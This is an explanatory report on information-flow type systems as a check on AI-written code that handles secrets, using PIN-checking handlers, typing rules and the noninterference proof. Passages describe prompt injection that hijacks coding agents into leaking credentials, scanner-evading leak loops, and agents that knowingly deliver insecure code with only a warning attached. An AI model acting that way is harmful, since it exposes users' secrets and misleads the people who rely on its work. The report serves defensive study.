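# Information-flow type systems as a check on AI-written code that handles secrets

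## How AI-written programs leak secrets

An information-flow type system is a programming language's rules for tracking where secret data can go. A programmer marks some data as secret and some as public, and the compiler rejects any program in which secret data could affect what an outsider sees. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the 1970s, but for most of that time it stayed in research languages that few working programmers used. It has become relevant again because language models now write a lot of code, including code that handles passwords, access keys and customer records, and often nobody reads that code closely before it runs.

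A *label* is a mark on a value or variable that specifies who may learn it. Two labels, secret and public, are enough for many purposes. Secret data (often called "high" in the research literature) is data an outside observer must not learn, and public data ("low") is data the observer may see. A *source* is a place where labelled data enters a program, such as a query to a table of passwords. A *sink* is a place where data leaves, such as a web page, a log file or a network connection. Sinks have labels too. A log that the whole support department and the hosting company can open is a public sink, even if its owners consider it private.

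### Three ways to leak a PIN

Suppose a bank asks a language model to write a handler, the piece of server code that runs when a request comes in. A customer types a four-digit PIN, the handler compares this guess with the stored PIN, and the caller gets back a yes or a no. The stored PIN is secret. The guess is public, since whoever typed it knows it already, and so is the answer. Here is a version with a very ordinary mistake in it:

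```python
def check_pin(customer, guess):
    pin = load_pin(customer)                 # source: secret
    log.info(f"{customer}: expected {pin}")  # sink: public
    return guess == pin
```

People and models both write log lines like this while debugging, then accidentally leave them in the code. The line contains an *explicit flow*, meaning that the program copies a secret into another value or computes another value directly from it. If the code reversed the PIN's digits or encoded them in base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters, which anyone can undo), the result would still depend on the PIN and still need a secret label.

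The next version has a friendly extra, a hint for customers who mistype:

```python
def check_pin(customer, guess):
    pin = load_pin(customer)
    too_low = False                          # public: sent with the reply
    if guess < pin:
        too_low = True
    return guess == pin, too_low
```

The program only assigns the constants `True` and `False` to `too_low`, but the PIN determines which one. By guessing the middle of the remaining range each time, a caller can find any PIN in at most 14 guesses instead of 10,000. This is an *implicit flow*, a leak of secret information through which branch of the program runs. The leak exists even when the assignment inside the `if` does not run, because a flag that stays `False` shows that the PIN is no higher than the guess.

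Implicit flows can look like a technicality, a matter of one stray bit here and there. They are not. These lines copy the entire PIN:

```python
for n in range(10000):
    if pin == f"{n:04}":
        copy = n
```

Every value that `copy` could receive is a public loop counter, and after the loop it equals the PIN.

The last faulty version returns exactly the right answers:

```python
def check_pin(customer, guess):
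    pin = load_pin(customer)
    for i in range(4):
        if guess[i] != pin[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The loop stops at the first wrong digit, so the handler takes slightly longer when more leading digits match. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most ten guesses for each position, 40 in all. Many information-flow checkers accept this program because their rules cover the values a program produces but not the time it takes.

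Even a flawless handler leaks some information about the PIN. Each rejection rules out one of the ten thousand possible PINs, and the bank has to allow this leak or nobody could log in.

### Permission to read a value, and what happens to it next

All of these handlers have permission to read the PIN, which they need to check a guess. Access control, the usual security tool, restricts who may read a value, such as which services and employees may query the PIN table. It doesn't limit what a program does with the PIN after reading it, so the program can put it in a log, an error message or an email. Information-flow control governs where the value goes after the read. A bank needs both, because even a perfect flow check on the handler doesn't protect the PINs if anyone on the internet can query the PIN table.

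Labels can also record trust instead of secrecy. An *integrity label* records how far the influences on a value are trusted. The forbidden flow runs inwards, from an untrusted source such as a web form to a sensitive sink such as a database command. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database instructions into a form field and the program executes them, is one such flow. Many security scanners look for these flows with *taint tracking*, which follows only explicit flows. It would find the PIN in the log but miss the implicit flow involving `too_low`.

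### Software that people keep, and programs that an agent runs at once

The bank's handler is kept in a repository, compiled and tested, and in principle a colleague reads it before customers use it. A lot of AI-written code is not handled this way. An *agent*, meaning a language model that acts on a computer through tools or through code it writes, may produce a ten-line script, run it within seconds and never look at it again. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) grades coding tools from L0, plain autocomplete, to L5, an agent that starts tasks by itself. It places one important security change at L3, where the agent begins to execute commands instead of only proposing them, and another at L4, where a person reviews the finished result instead of approving each step. If a script runs as soon as it is written, any check has to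 happen between the writing and the running.

The sinks differ as well. Suppose a support agent at the bank is asked "why can't this customer log in?" and writes a script that fetches the customer's record and prints it. The printed text, which would be harmless enough on a programmer's own screen, goes back into the model's context window (the block of text the model reads at one time). From there it can reach the company that runs the model, the reply to the customer, or the next script. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the add-on packages of instructions and scripts that extend agents, lists this route among the channels that existing secret detectors do not cover.

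It also matters whether a model leaks the PIN carelessly or on purpose. A hijacked model in effect leaks it on purpose, as a hostile one does, because an attacker has redirected its behaviour through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads while working. Hijacking seems to be rare in the one place where researchers have counted it on a large scale, which is GitHub, the main public host for source code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI systems in issues, code submissions and comments there, but most were not attacks. Some projects hide markers to coordinate their own agents, for instance, and others hide text to keep agents away. About one item in 3.3 million contained an attack, which by the paper's figures is somewhere around forty in total.

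The attacks Nakibly and Babo found targeted agents that sort bug reports, review code and run automated builds, and build machines tend to hold credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined 6,943 machines compromised by one piece of credential-stealing malware. The machines held 33,185 distinct secrets, and 59% of them were build machines rather than personal computers.

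How strong a check has to be depends on who writes the code. A careless model writes the log line, and perhaps the friendly hint, but it has no reason to write a ten-thousand-step loop that copies a PIN one comparison at a time. An attacker might write that loop to get past a scanner that only looks for direct copies. Taint tracking may therefore be a decent defence against mistakes but close to useless against deliberate leaks.

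### How often AI-written code goes wrong

The most detailed evidence on finished applications comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. *Vibe coding* means describing an application in plain language and letting an AI agent write nearly all of it. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from descriptions. From 74,800 repositories, they kept the 9,041 in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved batch of changes) and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet.

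The flaw counts come from a random sample of 200 of the live applications in the pool of 9,041. Two AI agents audited the sample, each using two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these independently and kept only those that both judged exploitable.

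The researchers found 1,186 vulnerabilities in the 200 applications, an average of nearly six each, and rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity. Of the applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information to outsiders.

I would not doubt the count much, but it does have a gap.

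The researchers did not run the same audit on small web applications written by people, so the 91% measures how insecure the AI-written applications are but does not show how they compare with human-written ones.

Controlled benchmarks have a different weakness, in that their results depend heavily on the tasks. The useful score counts only code that both works and is secure, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out. In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks with funding from Checkmarx, a security company that said it had no hand in the design or the conclusions. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but working code that also avoided the flaw each task was built around only 24% to 36% of the time, Lagonsin reported in *AI coding models make working code,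 not secure code* (2026). By contrast, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with the model Sonnet-5.5 produced working and secure code in 86.7% of runs, with five runs on each of 48 tasks. Different models account for some of the gap, but the tasks probably account for more, since one of Kabanov's two benchmarks placed the models inside real projects, at points where vulnerabilities had once occurred.

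The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode, which sells code scanners and uses its own to grade the models. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that models had passed its security tests 62% of the time on average, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the record at 73%. The average was 56% in Veracode's July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Vonk (2026) found in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the scores for the four types of flaw average 50.4%, not 62%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. The set of models had also grown from 11 to 18, so the addition of newer models may explain part of the rise.

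Models passed about 84% of the tests for SQL injection and 87% of those for weak cryptography, but only 12.6% of those for log injection, in which an attacker slips text into a log through an input field, for example to forge entries. Vonk explains that avoiding log injection means following data through a whole application. That may be true of real software, but it fits the test poorly, because each task asks the model to complete a single function from a comment, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). It seems more likely that models have learned that putting user input in a database query is dangerous but have not learned the same about logs. If so, a checker that treats the log as a sink would supply what the models lack.

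Three of Veracode's four types of flaw involve untrusted data flowing in, and the fourth is weak cryptography, so the 62% doesn't measure how often a model would log the PIN. The closest figures concern credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so the number per commit fell slightly. Of the commits that Claude Code helped write, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and publish. People may also use Claude Code more for projects that need a lot of keys.

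Asking for secure code helps, but how much varies considerably between studies. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write six applications twice, once from a plain specification and once with an added page of general security requirements. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, 13 of them high or critical. The versions with security requirements had 24, none of them high or critical, although some of the difference could be luck because each version was run only once. In Kabanov's tests on real projects, a short instruction to follow security best practice gained only 1 to 8 percentage points.

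Deng and colleagues also replayed 70 of their vulnerabilities, giving agents the original task again under eight conditions. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, while switching to a stronger model made no real difference (26.2%). In 90 of the 434 bad runs, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment attached. Kabanov saw the same thing. Deng and colleagues conclude that an unresolved risk should block the work instead of ending up in a comment. A compiler can block the work by rejecting the program.

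### Which of these flaws labels could catch

A type system can only catch leaks that happen in the program it checks, and many of the reported flaws happen somewhere else.

| Reported flaw | Where the problem lies | Could labels catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens encoded in base64 and saved in the browser (Deng and colleagues) | Explicit flow of a secret | Yes, if browser storage counts as a public sink |
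| Script prints a credential into the model's context (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*) | Explicit flow of a secret | Yes, if printed output counts as a public sink |
| Outside text written into a web page unescaped (Deng and colleagues) | Untrusted data reaching a sensitive sink | Yes, with integrity labels |
| Server fetches any address a user supplies (Andročec) | Untrusted data reaching a sensitive sink | Yes, with integrity labels |
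| Eleven older handlers lack a newly added key check (Deng and colleagues) | Missing check in the program | Only if labels name the owner of each record |
| Database has no rule limiting who reads which rows (Deng and colleagues) | Database settings | No |
| Key pasted into source code (Andročec) | The source file itself | No |
| User publishes a database backup on GitHub (Deng and colleagues) | A person's action after the program ran | No |

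Deployed sites have had this missing database rule. An official vulnerability record from 2025, which Deng and colleagues cite, describes sites built with Lovable whose databases let attackers read arbitrary users' data without logging in. The application's own code could pass any information-flow check in such a case, because the attacker can query the database directly and the stolen data never goes through that code.

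Keys pasted into source code leak in a different way, when somebody publishes the file, possibly before the program has ever run. In one application, the agent followed the user's written instructions to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and then commit it to the repository. A scanner that searches text for things that look like keys is the better tool here. Andročec's results support using one, since hard-coded secrets caused both of the critical flaws in that study, and each flaw let an attacker forge a login.

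Andročec also found an application whose administrative log page was open to anyone. This flaw is a missing access check, but it makes the log a public sink. If the bank's log had such a page, anyone on the internet could read the PIN in it, and a checker configured to treat the log as private would have accepted the program.

Deng and colleagues sorted their flaws by the categories of OWASP, a foundation that publishes a standard list of web security risks. Those categories do not correspond to flows, so they give only a rough idea of the share that labels could catch. Injection, which is almost by definition a flow of untrusted data, made up 17%. Adding every cryptographic failure brings the share to about a quarter, though not all of those are flows. The largest category was broken access control at 29%, and whether labels could catch those flaws depends on how detailed the labels are.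 With only the labels "secret" and "public", a checker cannot distinguish a handler that shows one customer another customer's record from one that shows customers their own. It could if the labels named owners, but somebody would have to write many more labels and get them right.

Whether a checker catches even the flaws in the "yes" rows depends on somebody's judgement. The application that saved login tokens in the browser encoded them in base64 with a function called `encrypt`. A checker that treats `encrypt` as an ordinary function keeps the secret label on its output and rejects the program. But if a programmer or a model trusts the name and marks the output as safe to release, the program compiles and the tokens leak.

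## The typing rules and what they guarantee

A checker applies fixed rules, so giving a function a reassuring name like `encrypt` doesn't affect the result. The checker needs an ordering of labels that defines which flows are allowed, and a rule for each construct in the programming language to identify the flows in a program.

### Which labels may flow to which

With two labels, public data may flow into secret variables, but secret data may not flow into public ones. This ordering is written public ⊑ secret, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Many organisations need more than two labels, and Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the structure that any consistent set of labels must have.

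If data may flow from label A to label B, and from B to C, then it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, because a program could copy it there in two steps anyway. Data must also be allowed to flow into a variable with the same label. Any two labels need a *join*, written A ⊔ B, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels. If there are also finitely many labels, including a lowest one for data that may go anywhere, the labels form a *lattice*.

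Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and data may flow from one label to another if the second set includes everything in the first. Medical data may not flow into a financial file, or vice versa. A report that draws on both gets the label {medical, financial} and may flow only to places whose labels include both categories.

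The lattice also saves work by letting a programmer label only the few variables that matter, such as the PIN and the log, while the compiler infers the rest. Smith points out in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* that this inference is efficient over a lattice but NP-complete over arbitrary orderings, so for some of those orderings the work could grow very quickly with the size of the program.

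### The rules for a small language

Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* turned the lattice into a procedure a compiler could carry out, but gave only an informal argument that the procedure was correct. Almost twenty years later, Volpano, Smith and Irvine's *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996) rewrote the procedure as a type system and proved it correct.

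They used a tiny language whose only values are whole numbers, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its main commands are assignment, sequence, `if` and `while`, and Smith's later version adds `skip`, which does nothing. It has no command for printing or sending, so a program produces output by assigning to a variable that somebody outside can read. The bank's log therefore becomes a public variable called `log`.

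To catch implicit flows, the checker also keeps a *program-counter label* (pc), the label of whatever an observer could infer from the program reaching the current line. It starts as public and rises inside any branch or loop whose condition depends on a secret. Denning credits the idea to J. S. Fenton, who had built it into the design of an abstract machine a few years earlier.

| Construct | Rule |
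|---|---|
| Constant | The label is public |
| Expression `e` | The label is the join of the labels of all the variables in `e` |
| `x := e` | label(`e`) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(`x`) |
| `c1; c2` | Check both commands under the same pc |
| `if e then c1 else c2` | Check both branches under pc ⊔ label(`e`) |
| `while e do c` | Check the body under pc ⊔ label(`e`) |

Most of the checking happens in the assignment rule, which requires the join of the expression's label and the pc to be no higher than the variable's label. The expression's label accounts for explicit flows, and the pc accounts for implicit ones. The checker examines both branches of every `if`, although only one will run. When the `if` or loop ends, the pc returns to its previous level.

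Volpano and colleagues' own version accepts the same programs but has no pc. Instead, it gives each command a type, and a command has type "secret" if it assigns only to secret variables. Both branches of an `if` with a secret condition must have that type. A command of type "secret" is also allowed in a public context, where it is harmless, but a command that assigns to a public variable isn't allowed in a secret context.

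The rule for constants labels them public on the assumption that nobody has written a secret into the source text. An agent that printed a credential in one script and pasted it into the next would break this assumption. The checker would then label the credential public and let it flow anywhere.

### Three PIN handlers, line by line

Let `pin` and `ok` be secret, and let `guess`, `tries`, `log` and `too_low` be public. This handler counts the attempt and compares the guess with the PIN:

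```
1  tries := tries + 1
2  if guess = pin then
3      ok := 1
4  else
5      ok := 0
```

On line 1 the expression, the pc and `tries` are all public, so the assignment passes. The condition on line 2 uses a public variable and a secret one, so its label is their join, secret, and the pc rises to secret for both branches. The constants on lines 3 and 5 are public, but joining their label with the pc gives secret. Since `ok` is also secret, both assignments pass, and the checker accepts the program.

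The second handler has the careless log line:

```
1  log := pin
2  if guess = pin then ok := 1 else ok := 0
```

Line 1 fails because the join of the secret expression and the public pc is secret, while `log` is public. It would also fail with `pin * 7 + 3`, since that expression contains `pin` too.

The third handler gives the friendly hint:

```
1  too_low := 0
2  if guess < pin then
3      too_low := 1
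```

Line 1 passes because no secret is involved yet. Line 2 raises the pc label to secret. Line 3 assigns a public constant to a public variable. A taint tracker would allow this, but the information-flow checker joins the constant's label with the pc label. The result is secret, so the checker rejects the assignment to a public variable.

Someone who wants the program to compile might relabel `too_low` as secret. Line 3 would then pass, but the customer needs to see the hint, and the line that copies `too_low` into the public reply would fail instead. Relabelling more variables can move the error to a later line, but can't remove it if the data still reaches a public sink.

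In the first handler, the bank has to tell the caller whether the guess was right, but `reply := ok` breaks the assignment rule just as the hint does. Under the rules, the answer that a login needs and the hint that it shouldn't give are the same kind of flow, because both depend on the PIN. This is the simplest useful program in this report, yet it can't reply without an exception to the rules called a declassification, an instruction that deliberately lowers the label.

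The loop that copies the whole PIN shows how the pc rises and falls:

```
1  n := 0
2  while n < 10000 do
3      if pin = n then
4          copy := n
5      n := n + 1
```

The loop condition is public, so the pc stays public inside the loop until line 3 raises it. If `copy` is public, line 4 fails. Line 5 passes because it comes after the `if` and runs regardless of the PIN.

### What a well-typed program guarantees

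*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced *noninterference*, which became the field's standard definition of "no leak". The paper models a computer as a machine that receives commands from several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands and running the machine again would leave everything the second group sees unchanged.

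For a program with variables, Volpano and colleagues changed the starting values of secret variables instead of deleting commands. Their definition needs one piece of vocabulary. A *memory* is an assignment of a value to every variable, and two memories μ and ν *agree on public variables*, written μ ≈ ν, if each public variable has the same value in both. A program c satisfies noninterference if, for all memories μ and ν:

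> If μ ≈ ν, and c started in μ finishes in μ′, and c started in ν finishes in ν′, then μ′ ≈ ν′.

The handler with the hint breaks this definition. Suppose it runs twice with a guess of 5000, first with the PIN 4000 and then with 7000. The two starting memories agree on every public variable, but the first run ends with `too_low` at 0 and the second with `too_low` at 1. The accepted handler satisfies the definition because `tries` goes up by one whatever the PIN is. In a larger lattice, the definition applies to each observer separately, with the variables that observer can see in place of the public ones. An observer at label τ can see every variable whose label may flow to τ.

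The definition covers only pairs of runs that both finish. The program `while pin = 1234 do skip` passes the checker because `skip` assigns nothing. It runs forever if the PIN is 1234 and stops at once otherwise, so anyone who notices that it has hung knows the PIN. A guarantee that does not rule out this kind of leak is called *termination-insensitive*.

The proof that every accepted program satisfies noninterference rests on two lemmas:

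- *Simple Security*: if an expression has label τ, it reads only variables whose labels may flow to τ. A public expression therefore reads no secrets.
- *Confinement*: if a command passes the checker when the pc is τ, it assigns only to variables with label τ or higher. A command that passes under a secret pc therefore changes no public variable.

Both lemmas follow almost immediately from the rules. The first holds because an expression's label is the join of the labels inside it, and the second holds because the assignment rule requires the assigned variable's label to be at or above the pc label.

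Suppose two runs of an accepted program start with the same values in their public variables, and we compare the runs command by command. An assignment to a secret variable leaves the public variables unchanged in both runs. An assignment to a public variable must use a public expression, which by Simple Security reads only public variables, so it has the same value in both runs.

If the condition of an `if` or `while` is public, it has the same value in both runs, so they take the same branch or both go round the loop again, and the same argument applies to the commands inside. If the condition is secret, the runs may take different branches or go round the loop a different number of times. But Confinement guarantees that neither run changes a public variable inside the branch or loop. The public variables agreed beforehand, so they still agree afterwards, but this step of the proof assumes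 that both runs terminate.

Earlier attempts at a proof attached a security tag to every value in the running program, updated the tags by Denning's conditions, and then showed that the compile-time analysis matched the tags. Volpano and colleagues objected that such a proof doesn't show that the tags themselves are right. Their own theorem is stated in terms of ordinary runs of an ordinary language, without tags. It also let them relax the rules so that a temporary variable created inside a secret branch can have a public label, even though its starting value can reveal which branch ran. This is safe because no command in that branch can assign to a public variable outside it.

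Snelting and Wasserrab (2008) later gave a computer-checked proof of the result in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*. There is little reason to doubt the theorem for this small language, but real languages have features that it lacks, and each new feature needs its own rules and an extended proof. Volpano and Smith added procedures in *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, but other features are harder to add.

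Exceptions can leak a secret even when no visible `if` depends on it. Smith gives a Java program that looks up an array position calculated from one bit of a secret. If the bit is 0, the position doesn't exist, so Java raises an exception and the program skips the next line, which would have recorded a 1 in a public variable. Repeating this for each bit copies the secret. A checker therefore has to treat every operation that might fail as a hidden branch.

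Threads allow worse leaks. In another of Smith's examples, three threads run concurrently, and each passes the rules above. The first thread examines the secret one bit at a time and uses secret variables to decide which of the other two goes first. Those two wait in empty loops, which the rules allow, and then write to the same public variable. The last write determines the public bit, so the program copies the entire secret. Later type systems catch this, for instance by forbidding public assignments after any command whose running time depends on a secret, but such rules also reject a lot of harmless code.

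### Why tests of single runs can't establish it

Some security rules apply to each run of a program separately. For example, a single run can break the rule "the program never writes to the network after reading a file." By contrast, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what the program does in its other runs. They call a requirement on the whole set of a program's runs a *hyperproperty*.

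When the handler with the hint runs with the guess 5000 and the PIN 7000, it ends with `too_low` at 1. A safe program that always sets `too_low` to 1 and never reads the PIN ends with the same values on the same inputs, so a test that examines only this run must pass both programs or fail both. For every other run of the leaky handler, some safe program also produces the same result. So if each test passes or fails a program based on a single run, and no test ever fails a safe program, the leaky handler passes any number of tests.

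Ordinary unit tests, including those that coding agents write for their own code, check one run at a time. A test that searches the log for the PIN would catch the careless log line, but it would miss the PIN in base64 and raise a false alarm whenever a customer number contained the same four digits.

Comparing two runs can reveal a leak. Clarkson and Schneider classify this form of noninterference as a requirement that two runs are enough to refute, so a tester can run the handler with two different PINs and look for any difference in the public results. Proving that no such pair exists is harder. For a single guess, 10,000 runs cover every PIN. Covering every possible guess as well takes 100 million, and even those runs could miss a handler written to leak only for one customer on one date. In Volpano and colleagues' language, where numbers have no upper limit, no finite set of runs is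 enough.

A prover can get around this by reasoning about two runs at once. In a method that Clarkson and Schneider call self-composition, the prover follows the program with a second copy of itself in which every variable is renamed. The claim about two runs of the original then becomes a claim about one run of the longer program: if the public variables and their copies start equal, they end equal. Type checking reaches the same conclusion with much less work, in one pass over the program's text.

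### Harmless programs that the rules reject

The price of that cheapness is that the checker rejects some programs that leak nothing. Suppose `greeting` is public:

```
if pin = 1234 then greeting := 1 else greeting := 1
```

The greeting is 1 whatever the PIN is. The rules still reject the program because they compare the label of `greeting` with the pc, regardless of the value assigned. They also reject `log := pin - pin`, which always writes 0, and `log := pin; log := 0`, which overwrites the PIN with 0. The definition of noninterference above permits that last program because it covers only final values. But a real log would have recorded the PIN before the second assignment, so there is good reason for the rules to be stricter than the definition here.

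More precise rules could accept some of these, but no checker can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. If `log := pin` comes after a calculation that doesn't involve secrets, the program is safe by the definition only if the calculation never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that in every case (this is the halting problem). A checker that always gives an answer must therefore either miss some leaks or reject some harmless programs, and the designers of these type systems chose to reject harmless programs.

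Moving the assignment out of the `if` is enough to fix the greeting. Other cases require substantial redesign, and whether programmers tolerate the checker depends heavily on how often those cases come up in ordinary software.

### Labels with owners and readers

A type system with only two labels can't distinguish a page that shows customers their own records from one that shows them somebody else's. This was the largest problem with checking the AI-written web applications that Deng and colleagues audited. Jif (Java Information Flow), an extension of Java, can distinguish them because its labels name people. Myers and Liskov describe how these labels work in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*.

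A Jif label is a set of policies, each with an owner and a list of readers. The bank might label Alice's record `{alice: alice, bank}`, meaning that Alice owns the policy and allows herself and the bank to read the data. Bob's record would have the label `{bob: bob, bank}`. The compiler rejects a handler that puts data from Bob's record on a page that goes to Alice, because Bob's policy doesn't list her as a reader.

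The join of two labels contains all the policies from both. A figure calculated from both records gets `{alice: alice, bank; bob: bob, bank}`, and only the bank can read it, because it is the only reader that both policies allow. Removing a reader or adding a policy is always safe, because neither change can give anyone new access to the data. Adding a reader is safe only if the new reader already has an existing reader's rights, as when a manager can act for an employee.

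Ownership also determines who may make exceptions. In Myers and Liskov's main example, Bob wants to use a tax program called WebTax but doesn't trust it with his finances. Preparer, the firm that supplies WebTax, has a private database that it doesn't want Bob to see. Bob's figures have the label `{Bob: Bob}` and the database has `{Preparer: Preparer}`. Anything the program computes from both has both policies, and neither party can read it. WebTax runs with Preparer's authority, so it can remove Preparer's policy from the finished tax form and return the form to Bob. It can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his data to the firm. Bob gets this protection without reading the program's code, and anyone who runs a program written by a model is in much the same position.

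The paper also includes a password checker similar to the bank's handler. The stored passwords have the label `{root: }`, where the owner is the system administrator and the list of readers is empty. Inside the `if` that compares passwords, the pc gains the labels of the user name, the typed password and the stored passwords, so the variable that records a match must have all of those policies. This is the same calculation as for `ok` in the small language, with longer labels.

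Early versions of Jif needed to know the name of every owner and reader at compile time, which is impractical for a bank that gains customers while its software is running. Chong, Vikram and Myers removed this limit in *SIF*, a framework for writing web applications in Jif, by letting a program create new owners and readers as it runs. They acknowledge that researchers have proved noninterference for many languages with security types, but not for any language as expressive as Jif. A program that passes the Jif compiler has therefore satisfied rules modelled on a proven system, which is good evidence of noninterference but not a proof.

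### Integrity labels as the mirror image

The same rules can protect a database from its users if we read "public" as "trusted" and "secret" as "untrusted". Trusted data may then flow into untrusted variables but not the reverse, and noninterference means that changing untrusted inputs never changes a trusted variable. Volpano and colleagues' theorem covers this reading without a new proof.

Suppose `query` is a trusted variable that holds a database command and `form` holds what a visitor typed. The assignment rule rejects `query := form`, the flow behind SQL injection. It also rejects a program that uses a menu choice in the form to pick between two fixed, harmless queries, because the choice makes the pc untrusted. This is a very common and sensible way to write a web page, but to allow it the programmer needs an *endorsement*, an instruction that raises the trust placed in a value. As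 with declassification, the theorem no longer covers a program that uses one.

Jif's integrity policies list writers, the people who may have influenced a value, instead of readers. Unlike adding a reader, adding a writer is safe because it only makes the data look less trustworthy, while removing a writer amounts to vouching for the data.

Integrity mirrors confidentiality except in one respect. A program can't leak a secret it never had access to, but it can ruin a result without access to anything. Myers and Liskov give the example of a function that is supposed to add two numbers but computes something else. Jif therefore gives every function its own integrity label and joins it with the label of the value the function returns.

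If a language model has read text that an attacker could have planted, the attacker may have influenced every line of code the model writes afterwards, including the constants. Labeling those constants trusted, as a simple integrity system does, assumes that the program's author is trustworthy. Without that assumption, the checker would have to label the model's whole program untrusted, and none of the program's results could reach a trusted variable without an endorsement.

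### Checking before the run and during it

All of these checks happen before the program runs. An alternative is to label the data and check each assignment as it happens, as Fenton's machine did. A run-time check accepts some harmless programs that a compiler would reject, because it examines only the branches that run, but it can itself leak information.

When the handler with the hint runs on such a machine, the machine stops it at `too_low := 1` if the PIN is higher than the guess. Otherwise the program finishes normally. The caller never sees the variable, but learns the same thing from whether the program crashed. Denning warned that a hostile program could break the rules on purpose and let somebody read the secret from the record of aborted operations. The machine could instead skip the forbidden assignment and continue without reporting an error, which closes the leak but makes programs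 very hard to debug.

Myers and Liskov point out that a compiler's error message reveals nothing about the data, since the compiler has only seen the program. An agent usually gets the error from a failed script back in its context and tries again. With run-time checks, each attempt could reveal a little more about the secret to the model, whereas a rejected compilation only gives it information about its own code, however many times it retries.

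Fenton's machine used variables with fixed labels. It seems more convenient to let labels change, so that a public variable becomes secret when secret data flows into it. Fenton found a short program that defeats this. Let `a` be a secret that is 1 if the PIN is below 5000 and 0 otherwise:

```
1  b := 0; c := 0
2  if a = 0 then c := 1
3  if c = 0 then b := 1
```

| After line | If `a` is 1 | If `a` is 0 |
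|---|---|---|
| 1 | `b` is 0, public; `c` is 0, public | `b` is 0, public; `c` is 0, public |
| 2 | `c` is still 0, public | `c` is 1, secret |
| 3 | `b` is 1, public | `b` is still 0, public |

In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` and still has a public label. When `a` is 1, skipping the assignment on line 2 reveals information about `a`, but the machine doesn't raise the label of `c` because no assignment ran. A compiler checks the assignment on line 2 whether or not it runs. It requires `c` to be secret from the start, so line 3 fails the check because `b` is public.

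Denning's remedy was to have a compiler find such variables in advance and insert instructions that raise their labels even when the branch doesn't run, but this still needs compile-time analysis. Fenton and others proposed restoring the old value and label of any variable whose label had risen inside the branch, which changes what the program computes.

Checking a program before it runs also has weaknesses. It relies on the program behaving as the compiler's model of the language predicts, and Denning noted that a fault such as an unchecked array bound, or a hardware failure, can produce flows that don't appear in the program's text. Some labels are also unknown until the program runs, such as those of files with different owners. Jif handles these with run-time tests on labels, and its compiler checks the code around each test so that the test's result doesn't leak information.

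## Deliberate release and how it goes wrong

The PIN handler that passed the typing rules can't report to the customer whether the PIN was right without a declassification, and more precise rules wouldn't change this. The reply is useful only because it depends on the PIN, and noninterference forbids that dependence. A payroll system that publishes the average salary also violates noninterference, as does a shop that sends out a document once the customer has paid.

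Most languages that control information flow therefore have an instruction for declassification:

```
reply := declassify(guess = pin)
```

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers define `declassify(e)` to return the value of `e` unchanged when the program runs, without encrypting, rounding or filtering it. It affects only the checker, which gives the result a public label whatever variables `e` contains. The pc label still applies, so the checker rejects `reply := declassify(1)` inside a branch that depends on the PIN. The programmer has to declassify the branch condition instead.

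Volpano and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. Without further rules, the checker would guarantee very little, because it would also accept `reply := declassify(pin)`. So researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that allow the login reply but still rule out cases like this one.

### Two comparisons that differ by one character

Suppose all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. An attacker who knows nothing about the PIN lacks log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. An equality test answers "yes" with probability p = 1/10,000, so the average amount of information in its first answer is

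> −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.0015 bits

Testing `guess = pin` leaks only a tiny amount because the answer is nearly always "no". The test behind the friendly hint, `guess < pin`, leaks more. If the attacker starts in the middle of the range, both answers are equally likely and the first one reveals a whole bit. Jia explains in *Information Flow Type Systems* that declassifying a comparison like this lets the attacker rule out half the secret's possible values.

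| | `declassify(guess = pin)` | `declassify(guess < pin)` |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the first answer | 0.0015 bits | 1 bit |
| PINs still possible after three answers | 9,997, unless a guess was right | 1,250 |
| Queries needed to be sure of the PIN | Up to 9,999 | At most 14 |
| Time needed at three queries a day | Up to about nine years | Five days |

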